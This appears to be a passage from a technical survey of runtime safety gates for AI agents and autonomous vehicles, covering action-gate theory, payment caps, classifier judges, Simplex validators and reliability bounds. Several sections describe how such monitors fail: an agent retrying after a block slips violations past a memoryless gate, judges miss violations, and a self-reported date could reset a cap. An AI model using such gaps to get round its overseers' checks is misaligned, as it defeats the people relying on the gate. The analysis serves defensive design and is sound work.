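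Half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the actions so far and blocks any action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. It is sound because a safety property can fail only through a bad prefix, and it is transparent because a compliant agent never proposes an action that would create one.

The other half shows that no gate can enforce a rule that is not a safety property. For such a rule, some endless sequence of actions x₁, x₂, x₃, ... breaks the rule even though every finite beginning of it could continue into a compliant run. When the agent proposes x₁, a transparent gate must allow it, because some compliant run begins with x₁. The gate must then allow x₂, because some compliant run begins with x₁ and x₂, and a deterministic gate always makes the same decision after the same history. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the gate allows the whole sequence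 and is not sound. Ray shows that letting the gate make random choices does not remove this limit.

Ray's example of a rule that no gate can enforce is "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." Suppose the assistant proposes to pay $600. If it is going to send the confirmation next, the run is compliant, so a transparent gate must let the payment through immediately. But the assistant might do nothing more after the money has gone, so a gate that allows the payment isn't sound. Blocking the payment or replacing it with a different action would break transparency.

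An edit automaton avoids the problem by delaying the payment, but Ray's definition of transparency forbids the delay. In practice, the result depends on the payment tool. If the bank lets the company cancel payments until midnight, a payment is not final when the assistant makes it. A tool that either pays and confirms in a single step or does neither would remove the gap between payment and confirmation.

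The company could also change the rule to a safety property, such as "make no payment without an earlier confirmation" or "make no payment while another is unconfirmed". The second does not guarantee that the assistant will confirm its last payment, but it limits the number of unconfirmed payments to one.

The theorem also assumes that blocking an action has no effect outside the gate, which is reasonable for most payments but not for a drone in flight.

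### The payments cap

A daily limit on transfers to each recipient is one of Ray's running examples. Under the payments assistant's cap of $1,000, the gate keeps a counter s for each recipient on each day, and allows a transfer of v dollars only if

s + v ≤ 1,000.

If the transfer goes ahead, the gate adds v to s. Suppose the assistant proposes these transfers in one day:

| Recipient | Transfer | Already paid | Sum | Verdict |
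|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed merchant | $600 | $0 | $600 | Allow |
| Seed merchant | $300 | $600 | $900 | Allow |
| Seed merchant | $200 | $900 | $1,100 | Block |
| Seed merchant | $100 | $900 | $1,000 | Allow |
| Haulier | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Allow |

The counter stays at $900 after the $200 transfer is blocked, so a later transfer of $100 is still allowed. If the program updated the counter before testing it, the gate would wrongly block the $100 transfer too.

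The gate is sound and transparent for this rule, but the rule doesn't limit total spending across recipients. Limiting the total requires a second rule with one counter for all recipients.

The assistant could send the merchant $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01, because each day has its own counter. Ray also requires the date to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date itself could report a new date whenever it reached the cap.

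### Checking the rules themselves

A company with dozens of rules would want software to check them for mistakes before a gate relies on them. A basic test is whether a rule can ever block anything. Suppose a rule prohibits emails after a user revokes the assistant's access, but the programmer forgot to make the revocation button set the flag that the rule reads. The gate would never block an email under this rule, even though it would be enforcing the rule correctly.

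Ray proves that this test is undecidable if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and that the gate can test for zero. No program can then carry out the test for every possible set of rules. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action exactly when an imitated program halts. Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether programs halt. The gate can still enforce such a rule, because each check involves only one more step of the imitated program.

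The test becomes decidable under three main restrictions: counters can only go up, each comparison is between a fixed number and one counter (plus the proposed amount if necessary), and one recipient's counters cannot affect another's. The payments cap meets all three because each day has its own counter, so nothing needs resetting. Caps on total spending, limits on the number of calls per day, authentication before access, and a ban on sending after revocation also meet them.

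Two shortcuts make the analysis possible. First, for a cap of $1,000 in whole dollars, every total above $1,000 has the same consequences, so the software needs to consider only the values from 0 to 1,001. Second, recipients do not affect one another, so if transfers can break the cap for any recipient, they can do so with that recipient alone, and the software can ignore the rest. Ray shows that the test is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The test may still take a very long time on a large set of rules.

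Some ordinary business rules fall outside these limits, so Ray's method does not cover them. "Never refund a customer more than they have paid" compares two counters with each other, and a rule on the day's total needs a counter that can go down if refunds reduce that total. A person may still be able to analyse such rules.

Basin and colleagues studied the related problem of deciding whether any monitor could enforce a given rule. They found that this problem is decidable, and PSPACE-complete, for rules expressed as regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. It is undecidable for context-free languages, which can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

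*ActGov* keeps its rules analysable by reducing every tool call to a finite set of records. Before the rules are used, a solver searches all possible records for a case in which the rules would permit something a safety requirement prohibits. This finds conflicts and gaps, but only relative to the written requirements. A rule can pass all these tests and still be wrong. For example, the reversed approval rule, which let an unapproved $900 payment through, would pass the basic test because it does block some payments.

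### When a rule needs judgement

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate's yes-or-no questions are answered correctly. For the cap, this means assuming the ledger is accurate. But a rule such as "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list" also depends on the email's content. Software can look up the recipient, but deciding whether the text contains personal data usually requires a language model or another classifier, which will sometimes be wrong.

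The gate can apply the rule consistently and still make the wrong decision if the judge's answer is wrong. If the judge misses a home address, the gate lets the email through, and if the judge mistakes an order number for a passport number, the gate blocks a harmless email. The solver's proof in *ActGov* has the same limit, because it covers what the rules do with the records but not whether a language model filled them in correctly.

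A judge typically gives each action a score, and the gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge. Its scores for acceptable actions follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and its scores for violations follow one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, and the overlap gives these rates:

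| Violations missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that any body of information has a best possible curve of this kind, which no further processing of the same information can improve. Extra information, such as earlier messages showing that the recipient asked for their own data, can improve the best possible gate and cannot make it worse, although a particular judge may use that information badly.

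Adding a second judge may help less than it appears to. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations, and the gate blocks an action if either objects. The pair misses 1% if their errors are independent, but still misses 10% if both overlook the same violations. Their individual error rates are not enough to tell which case applies.

Long tasks make the trade-off harsher. If a judge misses a proportion β of violations, and an agent proposes H violations in one task, the chance that at least one gets through is

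1 − (1 − β)ᴴ,

assuming that the errors are independent. With β at 5% and 20 violations, this is 64%. Holding it to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.26% per action, at which the artificial judge would block 62% of acceptable actions. Twenty violations in one task is an extreme case. If each of the 20 actions has only a 10% chance of being a violation, the same 5% miss rate lets at least one through in about 10% of tasks.

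Ray also shows how to set the threshold from examples. An engineer collects n known violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If δ is the highest acceptable proportion of unsafe tasks and each task has H actions, the threshold is the score whose position in the list is (n + 1)δ/H rounded down. This keeps the expected proportion of unsafe tasks at or below δ if future violations are statistically like the examples.

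With δ at 5% and 20 actions per task, the position rounds down to zero if the engineer has fewer than 399 examples. The gate then blocks every action, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the agent useless.

### Why logs of an ungated agent mislead

The calculations for long tasks also assume that blocking an action does not change what the agent proposes next. But after a refusal, an agent may give up, ask for help or try something else. Logs of an agent running without a gate contain no refusals, so they do not show how it would respond to one.

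Ray uses two hypothetical agents to prove that this gap can matter. Their logs are identical when there is no gate. Each agent's first action is a violation with probability q, and if the gate allows that action, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, so a gate that must prevent all violations has to block the first action every time. After a block, one agent stops, while the other proposes a new action that is a violation with probability p, so the gate has to block that too.

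The average number of acceptable actions blocked per task is 1 − q for the agent that stops and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for the agent that tries again. If q is 20% and p is 50%, the averages are 0.8 and 1.3. No number of ungated logs would be enough to distinguish the two agents.

Retries can also make a gate much less safe than an engineer might expect from ungated logs. In another of Ray's examples, the judge gives a high score to 40% of first proposals, and 80% of these are violations. It gives the other 60% a low score, and 20% of these are violations. An engineer might decide from these logs to block proposals with high scores, and expect violations in only 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of tasks.

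But in this example the agent always tries again after a block, and its second proposal always gets a low score, so the gate lets it through. Violations make up 60% of these second proposals. They add 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percentage points to the 12% the engineer expected, so violations occur in 36% of tasks. Without the gate, the figure would have been 44%.

A gate that remembers its own refusals can do better than one that doesn't, because a retry after a high score is much more suspicious than a retry after a low one, even when the retries have the same score. Ray calculates the minimum average number of acceptable proposals a gate must block per task to keep violations to 5% of tasks. The minimum is 0.551 for a gate with full memory, 0.863 for one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed score threshold.

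The 0.551 figure depends on choosing at random between two strategies at the start of each task. A deterministic gate with full memory would have to block 0.72. It would refuse both high-scoring and low-scoring proposals, but allow a retry only after a low-scoring one.

An assistant cannot get past the $1,000 daily cap on payments to the merchant by retrying, because Ray's definition of soundness covers every possible series of proposals, including those that respond to earlier refusals. When a rule needs judgement, each retry is another chance for the judge to miss a violation. Measuring how often this happens requires running the agent with the gate on. When Ray did this with a language-model agent, some attacks succeeded only in the runs with a gate.

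## Proofs and simulations of keeping a vehicle within a safe region

A vehicle keeps moving when a validator blocks its command, so the validator has to check both whether a command would break a rule and whether the vehicle could still avoid harm after carrying it out. Engineers can prove that some validators always leave the vehicle a way to avoid harm, provided the vehicle moves as their equations predict.

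### The safe region

The proof is simplest for the Simplex architecture, which Sha's group demonstrated on an inverted pendulum. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. The advanced controller is the agent, which performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller is the recovery function, which is certified to keep the vehicle in a safe region. The decision module is the validator, which is also certified in advance and hands control to the baseline controller when the vehicle is about to leave that region.

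Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its recovery function brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond. From a speed of v, the distance it needs to stop is

0.2v + v²/(2 × 5).

At 20 m/s, the car travels 4 m before the brakes respond and 40 m afterwards, so it needs 44 m to stop. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the car stops 6 m short of it.

Now suppose the validator decides every half second, and the agent proposes to hold its speed. By the next decision, the car would be 40 m from the obstacle and would need 44 m to stop, so the validator must refuse the command now. The car stops 6 m short of the obstacle if it brakes at once, but hits it at about 6 m/s if it starts braking half a second later.

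At 40 m the car has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues define the constraint set as the states that break no rule, and the safe set as the states from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

The validator must not let this car hold its speed at any distance below 54 m, which is the 10 m it would travel plus the 44 m it would then need to stop. A monitor that tracks only the car's behaviour, as ASTM F3269 permits, has no access to the agent's next action and must allow for the worst case. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², such a monitor must start braking at about 61 m.

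### Why the vehicle stays in the region

Let S be the set of states from which the recovery function would avoid the obstacle if it took control and kept it. Phan and colleagues describe a two-part test. In this case, the car must not hit anything before the next decision, and it must be in S when that decision comes.

Suppose the car starts in S. If the validator allows a command, the car will be in S at the next decision, because the test requires it. If the validator refuses the command, the recovery function begins a stop that avoids the obstacle. At the next decision, half a second later, the rest of the stop still avoids the obstacle, so the car is still in S. The same reasoning applies at every later decision. The car also cannot hit the obstacle between decisions, because the test covers that interval and the stop is safe throughout.

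The argument holds whether the agent is a neural network, a learner driver or a program that chooses commands at random.

The argument depends on a full description of the state, including whether the brakes are already on. A car that starts to brake at 44 m is 40 m away and still moving at 20 m/s when the brakes respond. A validator that used only distance and speed would count the 0.2 s delay again and wrongly conclude that the car could not stop.

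### Switching to the backup or adjusting the command

A Simplex validator either passes the agent's command unchanged or replaces it with the recovery function's, which for the car means full braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can be unpleasant for passengers and hard on machinery. Control may also switch rapidly back and forth as the car brakes, the agent regains control, and the car accelerates towards the limit again. One remedy is to keep the recovery function in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system does this, keeping control until the aircraft's path is clear.

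The alternative is a filter that changes the command as little as possible. If the agent proposes u_des, the filter chooses the command u that minimises (u − u_des)², among the commands that the vehicle can carry out and that satisfy the barrier condition:

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the vehicle's state, such as its speed and its distance from the obstacle.
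- h(x) is the barrier function, a measure of the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge.
- ∇h(x) gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state.
- f(x) is how the state changes without any command, and g(x)u is the change that the command u adds.
- α is a function that always increases and equals zero when h is zero.

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes. Well inside the region, α(h) is large, so the filter allows the margin to shrink. At the edge, α(h) is zero, so the filter prohibits any command that would reduce the margin.

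For the car, ignoring the 0.2 s delay to keep the formula short, the margin can be the distance left over after a full stop, h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle. Let u be the car's acceleration, and let α(h) equal h per second. The condition becomes

−v − (v/5)u + h ≥ 0, or u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

If an obstacle appears 50 m ahead when the car is doing 20 m/s, h is 10 and the limit on u is −2.5 m/s². The filter therefore applies half the available braking, unless the agent is already braking harder. If h fell to zero, the limit would be −5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, so some command always satisfies the condition. The margin can shrink by at most h per second, so it can approach zero but never becomes negative.

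The filter can brake more gently because it starts sooner. With this choice of α, the filter makes a car approaching at 20 m/s start slowing at 60 m, while a switch that checked continuously could wait until 40 m. If α were doubled, the filter would start at 50 m. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle accelerating towards a wall, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches for this reason.

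The margin has to include speed. If h were only the distance to the obstacle, its rate of change would be −v, so the command u would not appear in the condition and the filter would have nothing to adjust. For a complicated vehicle, the hard part is finding an h for which some available command always satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues say that the known methods do not generally scale to such vehicles and may produce a region much smaller than the true safe region. That would restrict the agent more than safety requires.

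### Checking the backup while it runs

Proving in advance that a backup controller is safe is also difficult for complicated vehicles. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking each backup plan during operation. At every step:

1. The agent proposes one command.
2. An unverified planner extends it into a sequence that starts with the agent's command and then takes the vehicle to safety.
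3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the vehicle would stay safe throughout and for ever afterwards, the module stores the sequence in place of the previous one. Otherwise it keeps the previous one.
4. The vehicle carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle and the agent proposes to hold its speed. The planner's sequence holds that speed for half a second and then brakes to a stop. The car would start braking at 50 m and stop with 6 m to spare, so the module stores the sequence. At 50 m the agent makes the same proposal, but the new sequence would start braking at 40 m and end in a collision. The module discards the new sequence and uses the next command in the stored one, which is to brake.

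Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the module accepts only safe ones. This holds whatever the agent and planner do, even if they produce nonsense or nothing at all. If a check takes too long, the vehicle carries on with the stored sequence.

A module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem covers transparency. The agent keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a way to safety, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. These conditions are demanding. With a weak planner, the module would block safe commands even from a perfect agent.

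In the first set of simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, robots started around a circle and swapped places with the robots opposite. The researchers limited the calculations available to the agent and planner so that they would sometimes fail. With seven robots, the planner produced crossing paths at the 11th step, and the stored sequence brought all the robots out safely. With 12 robots, the module rejected 10 proposals, but every robot still reached its target. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7.

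The module tests whether a sequence stays safe for ever by checking that the robots' straight-line paths do not cross after the last command, but paths can come too close without crossing. For example, a fast robot could overtake a slow one on a parallel path 1 unit away, which would pass the test but break the 1.7 limit. This may be unlikely in these simulations, because the planner sends the robots outwards from the circle. Still, the theorem assumes a correct module, and this module could accept an unsafe sequence.

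The second set of simulations used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. Each aircraft flies towards the far side of a circle, so without any avoidance they would all meet in the middle. The planner relies on neural networks that compress a very large table of collision-avoidance advice, which engineers had designed with two aircraft in mind. The module required a separation of 1,500 ft. These were the closest approaches:

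| Aircraft | Networks without the module | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The module let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes. The test of permanent safety is also sounder for the aircraft than for the robots, because it requires every pair to be moving apart, and two aircraft moving apart in straight lines at constant speed will continue to do so.

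Computing time could be a problem with many aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop, so a single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about 7 s of flight in the 2 s between decisions. A safe sequence may need more than 7 s to separate them all. More processors or faster code would help. Running out of time would take control away from the agent but would not make the aircraft unsafe.

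### When the model or the retreat is wrong

All these proofs assume that the vehicle moves as the model predicts. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 54 m to stop from 20 m/s. A validator designed for 5 m/s² might start braking 50 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at nearly 6 m/s even though the validator followed its rule exactly.

Engineers can deal with this by proving safety for a range of conditions. If they assume that the brakes always achieve at least 4 m/s², the validator must stop the car from holding its speed once less than 64 m remains. On a dry road this is 10 m sooner than necessary, so the extra protection causes some false blocks. On ice, where the brakes might achieve only 2 m/s², the car would need 104 m and the proof would no longer apply.

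Mehmood and colleagues tried a similar approach with the seven robots. They allowed for errors in the measured positions and speeds, or for small random pushes at every step, and had the module calculate everywhere each robot might end up. They measured how long this calculation took, which was about 2 milliseconds or less, but did not count collisions. With errors in the measured speeds, the range of possible positions grew over time because the robots followed a fixed sequence and did not correct their course. Long sequences are therefore harder to approve than short ones.

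The size of the range usually has to come from testing. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that thresholds set this way are evidence of how a system behaves, not formal guarantees. A thousand test-track stops at 4 m/s² or better make it reasonable to rely on that figure, but they do not prove that the vehicle will be able to brake that hard on another road.

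The vehicle also needs somewhere safe to go. A car that stops in a motorway lane avoids the obstacle ahead, but a lorry may hit it from behind, and the proof covers only the obstacle. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. The first stored sequence in the F-16 simulations has every aircraft circle indefinitely, but real aircraft would run out of fuel. Circling is more plausible as a way to give a person time to intervene, as Mehmood and colleagues suggest for a swarm.

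For a ground rover, Phan and colleagues use the last power station it visited as the retreat. The rover's backup navigation software guarantees that the trip back will use no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station, but the advanced navigation software does not. If the rover has used 40% of its battery since leaving, it may go on only if it still has at least 40%, plus twice the most it could use before the next decision. This margin is doubled because the energy used drains the battery and may add an equal amount to the energy needed for the trip back. The navigation software must also switch to its backup at the same moment as the software that chooses destinations. If only the destination software switched, the rover could head for the station by a longer route and run out of power on the way.

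Two recovery functions can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate validators guard against each danger, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. That may be the right priority, but separate proofs for the two rules do not guarantee that the aircraft will obey both.

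### Obstacles that the agent misses

The braking calculation assumes that the validator has the obstacle's correct position. Zheng and colleagues consider a pedestrian who is missing from a vehicle's internal description of the scene. Reasoning from this description can be formally correct and still wrong about the world. If the agent's camera software fails to detect the pedestrian and the validator uses the same software, the validator will calculate that the road is clear.

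*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which the validator has its own obstacle detector. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and groups the measurements by simple geometry. It does not use machine learning or try to identify the object. If the agent misses an obstacle that matters, the validator stops the car.

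The detector comes with a guarantee that it will find an object of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the software. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m. The detector is then sure to find a box 0.4 m high only within 30 m. With the same brakes as before, a car has to travel at no more than about 16 m/s to stop in that distance. If the lidar scans twice a second, as it did in the simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the car may go another half second before the first scan within 30 m, so the limit falls to about 14 m/s. A separate detector therefore protects the car only below a certain speed, which depends on the smallest obstacle that matters.

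Perception Simplex also stops too often. Its detector has no lane information, so it can stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side. Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce these unnecessary stops by letting the agent and the validator exchange information.

The validator can report the obstacle to the agent and let it propose another action, such as changing lanes. If the new proposal also fails the check, the car brakes. This keeps the car safe as long as it can still stop after the second attempt. The car at 50 m has only 6 m to spare, which it covers in 0.3 s, so the validator must include the time the agent takes to respond in the delay.

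The validator also uses the agent's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Safety standards normally prohibit a validator from relying on unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane estimate does not weaken the original guarantee if lane detection and the agent's obstacle detection do not depend on each other, and only obstacle detection fails. They rule out using any information that the agent's obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then affect both detectors.

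They tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked obstacle, clear weather and no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands that the agent had given on an empty road. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
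|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. The case for safety rests on the proof, since ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves. They are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

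The driving model in CARLA could not accept information from the validator, so Bansal and colleagues tested that direction of communication in another simulator, nuPlan. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, because the agent sometimes began changing lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. They have not yet tested both directions together in one vehicle.

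Synergistic Simplex is weak when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. If the agent missed an obstacle, Perception Simplex would still brake, but Synergistic Simplex might place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues give a formula for this risk. Suppose that a wrong lane estimate causes an accident directly 20% of the time, that a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and that a wrong lane estimate misleads the validator half the time. When both faults are present, the formula gives an accident probability of 92% for the agent alone, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

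They regard this as outside the guarantee of either design, and say that using lane information adds no new kinds of failure. The second claim is hard to accept, because the older validator would have stopped the car in this case. The two faults may also tend to occur together. Their proof counts lane detection and obstacle detection as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same camera and lidar, in which case glare could make both fail at once.

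The separate detector protects well against faults in the agent's software, but not against faults in the sensors. Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works correctly. If the lidar fails or wrongly reports a clear road, the detector can't find obstacles, and the validator needs a second type of sensor, as it did with the drone's bad altimeter.

They also assume that obstacles do not move. The guarantee still holds if an obstacle is moving away, since this gives the car more room. But an oncoming vehicle may hit the car even after the car has stopped, and a pedestrian may step into the road too late for the car to stop. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing and oncoming traffic as an open problem.

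## Probability models and standards for the hazard level

The proofs for vehicles hold only while their assumptions are true. To determine how much a validator lowers the hazard level, an engineer also has to estimate how often it will fail to prevent harm and how severe that harm will be.

### Severity and likelihood

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard for military equipment that dates from May 2012, rates every hazard on two scales. The severity scale runs from negligible to catastrophic, and a catastrophic accident is one that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. The likelihood scale runs from improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, to frequent. Together, the two ratings give a risk level:

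| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A validator usually moves a hazard down a column of the risk matrix, lowering its probability but not its severity. If the survey drone falls on someone, the injury is as bad as it would have been without a validator, so the validator can only make such accidents rarer. Even a large improvement may leave the risk level unchanged. If a validator turns frequent fatal accidents into occasional ones, the level is still High. No validator can bring a potentially fatal hazard below Medium, which requires eliminating the hazard, for example by replacing the drone with a camera on a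 mast.

Some validators do reduce severity. The cap on the payments assistant's total spending limits how much money can be lost, and braking that starts too late to prevent a collision still lowers the impact speed.

The standard also ranks remedies from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered features that interrupt an accident, warning people, and relying on signs, training and protective equipment. An action gate is an engineered feature, and an alert to the operator is a warning. Engineers who follow this order would consider a lighter drone before adding a gate to a heavy one.

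### Why the failure rates do not multiply

Suppose the drone's agent fails on 1 landing in 1,000 and its validator fails on 1 in 100. Multiplying these rates gives the correct rate for both failing, 1 landing in 100,000, only if the failures are independent. But a landing that is hard for the agent is often hard for the validator too.

In an invented example, 1% of landings take place in fog, which confuses both programs:

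| | Fog | Clear weather | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fails | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Validator fails | 50% | about 0.5% | 1% |
| Both fail | 5% | 0% | 0.05% |

The agent and the validator both fail on 1 landing in 2,000, 50 times as often as multiplying their failure rates suggests. The validator's overall failure rate is only 1%, but it misses half of the agent's failures because those failures all happen in fog, where the validator is also less reliable.

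Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act correctly to avoid harm, such as a landing. If two programs fail on a random demand with probabilities pA and pB, the chance that both fail is

pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB),

where θA and θB are the programs' chances of failing on each particular demand. The covariance, Cov, measures how far these chances rise and fall together. It could be negative if the validator found the agent's difficult landings easy, but it is generally positive. Engineers typically don't know its value and cannot easily estimate it.

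Experiments have found that a second program can help considerably on average, so Littlewood and Rushby don't dismiss the approach. But it is difficult to work out how much a second program helps a particular system.

### A bound that avoids the covariance

One solution is to use the chance that the validator has any flaw at all, instead of the chance that it fails on a random demand. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that the code was free of faults. The second was hard-wired and much simpler, so it was at least conceivable that its design had no faults.

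Littlewood and Rushby call a program perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. Let pA be the chance that the agent fails on a random demand, and let pB now be the chance that the validator is imperfect, which means that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if the agent fails and the validator does not prevent the harm.
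2. A perfect validator always prevents the harm. A system failure therefore requires both a failure by the agent and an imperfect validator.
3. Assume that an imperfect validator fails every time the agent does. This is the worst case, so the true chance of system failure is no higher than the chance that the agent fails and the validator is imperfect.
4. Any flaw in the validator was there before the demand arrived. If pA and pB are known, learning that the validator is imperfect gives no information about whether the agent will fail on this demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

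The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

If the agent fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the validator is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

Fog does not affect this argument because it changes only how often an imperfect validator fails, and step 3 already uses the worst case for that. The validator in the fog example is certainly imperfect, so its pB is 1 and the bound is 1 in 1,000. That is no better than the agent alone, but the bound still holds because the actual rate is 1 in 2,000.

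The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over the possibilities that the validator is perfect and that it is flawed. Suppose a company's drones make 10,000 landings with the same software. There is a 99% chance that the validator is perfect and prevents every failure, and a 1% chance that it is flawed, in which case the company should expect about ten failures in the worst case. Buying more drones does not spread this risk, because they all run the same validator.

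*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the two probabilities using two urns. One contains every demand the system could face. The other contains every program that comparable teams could have written for this job using the same methods. Building the validator amounts to drawing one program from the second urn. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe this population of programs.

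An engineer can measure pA down to about 1 in 10,000 by testing, if the tests use each kind of demand as often as it occurs in practice and the engineer can reliably recognise a failure. Assessors judge pB from the validator's simplicity, proofs about its code, and tests in which it never failed. A single failure shows that the validator is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole program must then be replaced. They consider values of pB from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that they had little idea what values assessors would choose in practice, because the concept was new.

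The bound also covers only design faults, not hardware failures, and it requires a simple connection between agent and validator, because a fault there could defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby first prove the bound for systems like Sizewell B, where either part can make the reactor safe. They then extend it to monitors of a working system, using failures per hour instead of failures per demand. Such a monitor only raises an alarm, so something else must take over safely when the agent loses control. In the drone, this is the recovery function.

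### Shared doubts and more cautious bounds

The fourth step assumes that pA and pB are known. In practice, an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be linked. If the agent fails a test because its makers misread a requirement, the assessor should worry that the validator's makers also misread it.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that the agent and validator share a fault, and assuming that such a fault makes the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes

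C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates if there is no shared fault. With C at 1 in 100,000 and the same figures as before, the total is about 2 in 100,000.

Suppose the engineers improve both PA and PB to 1 in 10,000. The product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still slightly above 1 in 100,000 because C has not changed. UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability of no less than 1 in 100,000 for shared faults. With C at this level, further proofs about the validator's code would barely reduce the total, and the engineers would do better to look for errors in the requirements.

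For monitors, Littlewood and Rushby argue that a simple safety check differs enough from the agent's own requirements to make C unnecessary. They replace C with an allowance for sensors and other mechanisms that the agent and monitor share. They think good design can make this allowance small, but it would not be small for a drone whose agent and validator use the same altimeter.

Littlewood and Povyakalo later developed a method that makes no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. This is because the combined claim can be false only if at least one of the separate claims is false, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the method as "multiply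 the claims and add the doubts". The method places no limit on how high the system's failure probability could be if the combined claim is false.

Testing is also weak evidence of perfection. Zhao and colleagues describe their earlier work in which an assessor starts with only a few beliefs about the validator, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with them. In the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests does not increase confidence that the validator is perfect, because a validator with an extremely small failure rate could also have passed them.

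Their 2017 paper therefore replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means having a failure probability below some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB,

where pB is now the chance that the validator is not quasi-perfect. The first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect validator, and assumes that they all happen when the agent fails.

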